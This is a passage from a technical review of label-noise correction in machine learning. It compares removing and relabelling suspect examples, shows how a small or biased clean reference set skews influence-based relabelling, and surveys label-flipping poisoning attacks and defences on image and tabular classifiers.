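Confident learning removed up to 2.8 times as many examples as the audit, including more correctly labelled ones, but the final accuracy was the same. Flipping a correct label does more harm than removing the example, so the audit's higher precision would matter more for relabelling.

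The main experiments test only removal, although the audit also proposes a new label for each flagged example. On the noisiest human labels for CIFAR-10, where 39% were wrong, the audit found 72% of the errors with a precision of 97%. If a detector did this well in binary classification, flipping the flagged labels would leave 12% of all labels wrong, while removing those examples would leave 16% of the remaining labels wrong. With ten classes, relabelling also requires choosing the correct new class. Across the settings where the true classes were known, the proposed label was correct for a median of 73% of the wrong labels.

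The audit may work less well on binary data. It compares where in the network an example's gradient is large and ignores the gradient's overall size and sign. By the gradient identity, an example's gradients under the two binary labels differ only in size and sign, so both labels give the same pattern. The audit then only checks which class's average pattern is closer. With more classes, changing the label also changes the pattern, which gives the audit more information.

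### Methods built to correct labels

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *A Data-Centric Framework for Detecting and Correcting Corrupted Labels*, present a method called Relabeler that is more cautious about changing labels. It first trusts examples whose labels agree with most of their nearest neighbours and trains a classifier on them. It then adds further examples whose labels this classifier predicts, and repeats until no more qualify. For each remaining example, it chooses the class y with the highest value of

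P(y given the input) × P(observed label given the input and y)

The second factor comes from a model of label noise. With binary labels and symmetric noise at rate r, the rule flips a label only if the classifier gives the other class a probability above 1 − r. Javanmard and colleagues derived the same threshold for retraining when the classes are equally common.

The experiments compare Relabeler with Docta, a method that relies on neighbours' labels, under instance-dependent noise. They report the share of changes that were correct and the share of labels still wrong afterwards. For binary labels, these two figures and the initial noise rate determine how many labels a method changed. The last column, calculated from this, shows how many labels would have remained wrong if the method had removed the same examples instead.

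| Dataset and noise | Method | Correct changes | Wrong after relabelling | Wrong after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clickbait headlines, 20% | Relabeler | 96% | 1.7% | 1.1% |
| | Docta | 85% | 3.7% | 0.5% |
| Clickbait headlines, 40% | Relabeler | 98% | 5.9% | 7.9% |
| | Docta | 69% | 21.7% | 12.2% |
| Source code, 20% | Docta | 24% | 38.9% | 18.0% |

At 20% noise, 96% of Relabeler's changes to the headline labels were correct, but removing those examples would have left cleaner labels, because about 99% of the labels it didn't change were right. At 40% noise, only about 92% of the unchanged labels were right, so relabelling was the better choice.

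On source code, Docta changed more than a third of the labels, and three-quarters of those changes were mistakes, so the share of wrong labels nearly doubled. Relabeler did little better at detection on the same data, with only 33% of its changes correct, and 19.9% of the labels were wrong afterwards. Relabelling cannot reduce the number of errors when fewer than half of the changes are correct, so Relabeler must have changed very few labels. Nguyen and colleagues report gains of up to 6% in the performance of models trained on the corrected data, but only relative to rival correction methods.

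### When neither treatment helped

*Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* (Dobles Montalvan, Mohsen and de Weerd, 2026) studies a naturally noisy binary dataset of 870,514 phone apps. The model predicts which apps Google will remove for breaking its rules, but the labels record only whether an app was still in the store at a later date. A label is therefore wrong when a developer withdraws a harmless app or when Google hasn't yet caught a spam app.

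Three detectors flagged apps with suspect labels. The first flagged apps with unusual features, the second flagged apps whose nearest neighbours mostly had the other label, and the third flagged apps whose labels disagreed with a simple classifier's predictions. With the training data unchanged, the model's AUC, the probability that it ranks a random removed app above a random surviving one, was 0.7927.

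| Flagged apps removed from training | Number flagged in full dataset | Change in AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual features | 43,527 | −0.0018 |
| Neighbours disagree | 232,125 | −0.0048 |
| Classifier disagrees | 264,694 | −0.0232 |
| All three detectors agree | 7,598 | −0.0003 |

They tried flipping labels only on apps that all three detectors flagged. Flipping these labels changed the AUC by −0.0006 from a baseline of 0.7941, for a model trained on 100,000 apps. With stricter detector settings, which flag more apps, the changes were +0.0001 and −0.0055. The study includes no significance tests, so the smallest changes may be due to chance. The results also don't show whether flipping would have done better or worse than removal on the larger flagged sets.

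Dobles Montalvan and colleagues give two explanations for the lack of improvement. First, the apps that all three detectors flagged make up less than 1% of the data, so even perfect corrections could hardly change an average over 261,155 test apps. Second, the larger flagged sets contain many difficult but informative apps, which the model needs to place its decision boundary. The second explanation fits the removal results, where AUC fell further as more apps were removed.

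The study's evidence that the flagged labels are wrong is weaker than it appears. A model trained only on the apps flagged by all three detectors had an AUC of 0.25, so it ranked most pairs of test apps in the wrong order. But two of the detectors select apps because their labels contradict the usual pattern. If 30% of apps with certain features survive by chance, a detector can pick out those survivors, and a model trained on them will learn the reverse of the usual pattern even though every label is correct. The study's comparison with antivirus results is more informative. Among the removals that security tools most strongly confirmed as malicious, apps flagged by all three detectors appeared at only 0.43 times the expected rate.

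The experimenters left the test labels unchanged, although these have the same faults as the training labels. If a corrected model classified an app as harmless, and the app had disappeared only because its developer withdrew it, the test would count that correct answer as a mistake. The experimenters therefore propose checking a sample of the flagged test apps by hand.

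## What if the clean reference set is small or biased, or labels were flipped on purpose?

Influence-based relabelling relies on the reference set for all its information about clean data. If that set is small or leaves out part of the population, relabelling can lower the loss on it while raising test risk. Deliberate label flips are a further problem, especially if an attacker can also access the reference set.

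### Why the reference loss becomes too optimistic

The reference set affects the influence formula only through v, the average gradient of the loss on its examples. In logistic regression, each example's gradient is its input multiplied by the model's error (the predicted probability of label 1 minus the true label). Kong and colleagues also used the reference set to choose the threshold.

The average loss on a random sample of clean examples is an unbiased estimate of test risk if the model was chosen without using those examples. Using the same examples to choose which labels to flip biases the estimate, because the flips fit chance patterns in the sample as well as real ones.

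Suppose the training set contains the same input 100 times with 60 labels of 1, which matches the true probability of 0.6. The model outputs 0.6 and has the lowest possible test risk, 0.6730. A reference set of 25 clean labels contains 13 labels of 1, or 52%, which is well within chance variation. Measured against this set, the training labels of 1 appear harmful, and flipping eight of them lowers the output to 0.52. The reference loss falls from 0.7054 to 0.6923, but test risk rises from 0.6730 to 0.6859.

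The fall and the rise are nearly equal, which is typical. When a correctly specified model with k parameters is fitted freely to m examples, both are about k/(2m) on average, by a standard approximation. Relabelling is less free because it can only move the model by changing labels, but with thousands of labels to choose from, it can come close to a free fit.

Kumar and Hemachandra argue that the reductions in reference loss in their theorems for DeGLIF are unbiased estimates of the reductions in true risk, because the clean nodes are a random sample from the clean distribution. This would hold if DeGLIF picked which nodes to change without using the clean sample, but it picks nodes because their estimated influence on that sample is high. Suppose many nodes have a true influence of zero, and sampling error makes each estimate +0.01 or −0.01 with equal probability. With a threshold of zero,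 DeGLIF flags only the nodes at +0.01, so it estimates a gain from each of them when the true gain is zero. The estimated reduction is a sum of positive terms, so it can never be negative, even when the changes increase the true risk. A higher threshold reduces this bias but doesn't remove it.

The problem was known before either method. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2019), who introduced the subsampling method UIDS in *Less Is Better*, described overconfidence on the set used for selection as common in influence-based subsampling. They warned that the resulting model can fail on new data, and randomized their selection to limit the risk.

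A separate test set gives an unbiased estimate of the final model's risk, provided nobody uses it to choose labels, thresholds or models. Kong and colleagues and Kumar and Hemachandra both measured their results on separate test data, so the bias in the reference loss doesn't carry over to their test scores. A test set can't prevent bad flips, though, and if it comes from the same source as the reference set, it will share that set's gaps.

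### How many clean examples are enough?

Kong and colleagues varied the size of the reference set for their digit classifier, with 40% of the 11,684 training labels flipped. Without treatment, the test loss was 0.5219.

| Clean examples | Relabelling, reference loss | Relabelling, test loss | Subsampling, reference loss | Subsampling, test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0679 | 0.3430 | 0.2388 | 0.4928 |
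| 200 | 0.0583 | 0.2080 | 0.2269 | 0.3873 |
| 500 | 0.0494 | 0.1396 | 0.2417 | 0.2783 |
| 1,000 | 0.0514 | 0.0847 | 0.2331 | 0.2409 |

With 100 clean examples, the relabelled model's test loss was five times its reference loss. Using 1,000 examples cut the test loss to a quarter but barely changed the reference loss, so the reference loss alone would make 100 examples look almost as good as 1,000. Subsampling had a similar gap between test and reference loss at 100 examples, even though its selection is random.

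Relabelling beat the untreated model at every size, but much of the gain in the best result may come from the clean labels themselves. By the earlier rule of thumb, 11,684 labels with 40% noise carry about as much information as 467 clean ones, so a reference set of 1,000 carries roughly twice as much as the whole training set.

Kumar and Hemachandra ran a similar test on the binary version of the Cora citation network. The table shows DeGLIF's accuracy for different numbers of clean nodes.

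| Noise | 10 nodes | 20 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91.1% | 91.4% | 91.3% | 91.4% | 91.5% | 90.9% |
| 35% | 74.9% | 76.2% | 78.5% | 80.0% | 82.4% | 82.3% |
| 50% | 55.8% | 56.3% | 57.8% | 58.6% | 60.8% | 63.1% |

At 10% noise, the size of the clean set made almost no difference, probably because the noisy labels already train a good classifier and few flips are needed. At 35% noise, a larger clean set raised accuracy by more than seven percentage points, but all of that gain came from the first 200 nodes. At 50% noise, even 500 clean nodes left the model slightly below the accuracy of always predicting the larger class, which is about 64%.

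Kumar and Hemachandra also tuned the threshold on a larger validation set, so these results don't show that ten clean labels are enough at low noise.

Sampling error is also more dangerous here than in an ordinary average. An error in v shifts the influence of every training example, so the mistaken flips all push the model in the same wrong direction instead of cancelling out.

### When the reference set leaves out a group

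A large reference set doesn't help if it represents the wrong population. Kong and colleagues assume that the reference set comes from the same distribution as the test data and leave other cases to research on transfer learning.

Suppose 80% of patients belong to group A and 20% to group B, and the model has no feature that separates them. The true label is 1 for 90% of group A and 20% of group B. A model trained on 100 correctly labelled patients in these proportions outputs 0.76 for everyone, which is the best single prediction for the whole population. If the clinic that supplied the reference set treats only group A, this output appears too low, so every training label of 0 counts as harmful. Flipping 14 of them raises the output to 0.90.

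| | Cross-entropy before | Cross-entropy after |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.390 | 0.325 |
| Group B | 1.197 | 1.863 |
| Whole population | 0.551 | 0.633 |

The reference loss improves because it measures only group A. Of the 24 labels that appear harmful, 16 belong to group B, although all of them are correct.

A reference set can also be unrepresentative by design. Jørgensen and colleagues calculated influence only on test images that the model had misclassified. This is reasonable for tracing the causes of errors, but it ignores cases where a training example helps the model reach the right answer. The method's reliability also varied. All ten of the most harmful training images for the handwritten digit had flipped labels, but only three of the ten for the chest X-ray did.

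### Flipping correct labels

Kong and colleagues suggest that flipping a correct but harmful label can make the model more robust, and their results provide some support for this. In the digit data without added noise, flipping 71 labels lowered the test loss, and most of those labels were presumably correct before the flip.

However, they measured average test loss, not robustness, and that average can improve while the model gets worse on rare cases. An unusual example may look harmful because it is the only one of its kind in the training set and the reference set has none like it.

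Feldman (2019) explains in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* why such examples can be valuable. A model memorises a label if it predicts that label after training on the example but probably wouldn't have without it. Feldman argues that the main obstacle to accuracy is often a shortage of data on rare and atypical cases, not noise in the labels. To get close to the lowest possible error, a model may then need to memorise labels that seem useless.

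For example, suppose 10% of all cases fall into 1,000 rare types, each making up 0.01% of the population. Each type has one true class, and only examples of that type help to predict it. In a training set of 10,000 examples, about 368 of these types appear exactly once, and they make up about 3.7% of future cases. A model that memorises those 368 labels gets these cases right. If the examples are deleted, the model has to guess, and its error rate rises by about 1.8 percentage points. If their labels are flipped instead, the error rate rises by about 3.7 points.

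A reference set is unlikely to prevent this. The chance that it contains a particular rare type is about 1% with 100 examples and 10% with 1,000. A rare example's influence score therefore depends mostly on how the example affects other kinds of cases.

Experiments on neural networks support the argument. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) found that networks memorise outliers and wrong labels, but also examples that significantly improve accuracy on similar-looking test images. They expect less memorisation to hurt under-represented groups most. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorisation may also help a model combine rare features from different examples.

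*SoK* (2023), a survey of memorisation, points out that a useful memorised example differs from a useless one by having a large effect on at least one test case. An average over the reference set can hide this effect. If an example greatly helps one reference case and slightly harms 99 others, its total influence may be positive, and a vote among the cases would go against it by 99 to 1.

The case for memorisation is weaker when labels are noisy. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) notes that memorising errors can then reduce performance, and that it is unclear how far the theory extends to typical datasets. But this is not a reason to flip isolated examples without other evidence, because under symmetric noise below 50% an observed label is still more likely to be right than wrong.

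### Groups on which the model does worst

Some methods look for the same conspicuous examples in order to keep them. *A Simple Remedy for Dataset Bias via Self-Influence* (Jung, Song and colleagues, 2024) studied datasets with a misleading pattern, such as faces in which most young people are women and most old people are men. Correctly labelled pictures of young men and old women contradict the pattern, just as wrong labels do. The paper calculated self-influence early in training, when the model relied mainly on the pattern, and used the highest-scoring examples to correct the model. Automatically flipping those labels would have strengthened the bias.

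In *Improving Subgroup Robustness via Data Selection*, Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues (2024) changed the objective instead. They estimated each training example's effect on every group in the reference set, gave more weight to groups with higher loss, and removed the examples that were most harmful by this measure. This requires group labels for the reference set but not for the training set. The table shows accuracy on the worst-performing group, with a linear classifier trained directly on a balanced reference set for comparison.

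| Dataset | Untreated | Trained on reference set | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, young or old | 56.7% | 70.4% | 75.6% |
| Faces, blond or not | 45.9% | 88.4% | 90.0% |
| Waterbirds and landbirds | 57.9% | 89.0% | 87.2% |
| Sentence pairs (three classes) | 67.2% | 74.7% | 76.0% |

Removal did better than training on the reference set in three of the four tasks. The exception was the bird data, where the reference set contained more examples of the worst group than the training set.

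In the example with groups A and B, the same weighting would make the 1s appear harmful instead of the 0s. Group B's higher loss raises its weight from 20% to 69%, which makes the output of 0.76 look too high. With the groups weighted by their true shares, neither label is harmful.

The gradient identity implies that flipping would again have a larger estimated benefit than removal, but Jain and colleagues tested only removal. Many of the examples they removed came from over-represented groups, where a flip could make a correct label false. They also found many labelling errors among the worst-scoring faces, but changing "young" to "old" wouldn't correct all of them. In one, platinum-blond hair was recorded as grey.

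Label errors can also disproportionately affect the measures of disparity between groups that are used to judge fairness, according to *Quantifying and mitigating the impact of label errors on model disparity metrics* (Adebayo, Hall and colleagues, 2023), as cited by Jain and colleagues. *Systematic analysis of the impact of label noise correction on ML Fairness* (2023) describes a suitable way to test relabelling, which is to add discriminatory errors to data assumed to be clean, correct them, and measure the fairness of the resulting model.

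### Labels flipped on purpose

An attacker can use the same influence estimates as a defender, but choose the label flips with the largest estimated rise in test loss instead of the largest estimated fall.

An attacker may also target a single prediction. According to the abstract of *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction*, relabelling fewer than 2% of the training examples can always reverse a prediction. In the paper's experiments, retraining on the changed labels reversed between 39% and 87% of the tested predictions, depending on the dataset and features.

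Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018) tested a label-flipping attack and a relabelling defence in *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks*. Their attacker knows the training data and the learning method, and has a separate clean sample. The attacker tries each possible flip, retrains the classifier each time, keeps the most damaging flip and repeats. With 100 training examples, flipping 20% of the labels multiplied a linear classifier's error rate by 2.8 on breast-cancer data, 6.0 on handwritten digits and 4.5 on spam.

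The defence relabels each training example with the most common label among its nearest neighbours if that label's share reaches a threshold. On all three datasets, this brought the error rate under attack close to the rate without an attack. When there was no attack, it made the classifier slightly worse. Paudice and colleagues set the threshold at 50%, which the more common of two labels always reaches, so the defence in effect replaced every training label with a nearest-neighbour prediction.

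The defence works because the most damaging flips tend to lie far from the decision boundary, surrounded by correct labels. But an attacker who flips most of the labels in a cluster could cause the defence to flip the remaining correct ones too, because their neighbours would outvote them. Paudice and colleagues left such coordinated attacks for future work.

*Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (Dey and Islam, 2026) shows how much such a check depends on the features it uses to find neighbours. Dey and Islam studied an attack that flips 3% of the labels in CIFAR-10, a ten-class image dataset. The trained model then assigns 99.7% of images from one class to the attacker's chosen class when they contain a hidden pattern, but its accuracy on ordinary images falls by only about three percentage points. A reference set of ordinary images therefore gives little sign of the attack.

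They applied the same neighbour check to three sets of features and measured its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a flipped label as more suspicious than an unflipped one. For an attack that made dogs look like cats to the model, the results were:

| Source of features | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Model trained on the flipped labels | 0.546 |
| Pretrained model that never used the labels | 0.967 |
| Model trained on clean labels | 0.995 |

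The first result is barely better than chance because the model has learned to fit the flipped labels. Influence scores use gradients from a model trained on the suspect labels, so they may have the same weakness.

Dey and Islam deleted the suspect examples instead of relabelling them. They found that better detection doesn't guarantee a safer model. Confident learning had a higher AUROC than their own check on two of four class pairs, but on the dog and cat pair it left 2.6 times as much attack success after retraining as their method did. On three of the pairs, about a quarter of the attack's effect remained after they used their own method.

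Other defences limit the effect of flipped labels without trying to correct them. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) describes a method by Levine and Feizi that divides the training data into separate parts without using the labels, trains one classifier on each part and takes a majority vote. Changing one label can change only one vote. If class 1 wins by 70 votes to 30, 19 flips cannot reverse the result, though the result may still be wrong.

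*AntiFLipper* (2025) is a defence for federated learning, in which many clients train a shared model without pooling their data. It flags clients whose reported accuracy is lower than their mix of labels would suggest. When 40% of the clients flipped all their labels, the shared model reached 72.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with this defence, compared with 69.2% with the best alternative. Detection was less reliable when attackers falsified their reports and the mix of labels varied greatly between clients.

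### If the reference set itself is tampered with

Paudice and colleagues assume the attacker can't reach the clean validation data. They consider this realistic for many applications, since people can check a small sample by hand before deploying a system. Influence-based relabelling needs the same assumption, because a few false reference labels can make it change many correct training labels.

Suppose the training set has 1,000 examples of a certain type of input, 950 of them labelled 1. The reference set has five examples of this type, all correctly labelled 1. To make the model predict 0 for this type, an attacker would have to flip more than 450 training labels, but could get the same result by flipping three of the five reference labels. The reference set then implies a probability of 0.4 for label 1, and the method lowers its reference loss by flipping about 550 correct training labels.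 Choosing the threshold on the same reference set wouldn't reveal the problem, because the reference loss does fall.

The method is especially sensitive to false reference labels when the model makes confident predictions. If the model gives the true label a probability of 0.99, a correctly labelled reference example has a gradient proportional to 0.01. Flipping the label reverses the gradient's direction and makes it proportional to 0.99, so one falsely labelled example cancels the gradients of 99 correctly labelled ones with the same input.

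Random errors in the reference set are less serious. Like symmetric noise in the training labels, a small share of them should make the model slightly underconfident without changing most of its decisions. Errors concentrated in one type of input can change its decisions on those inputs, so each important group in the reference set needs to be checked separately, even if the overall error rate is low.
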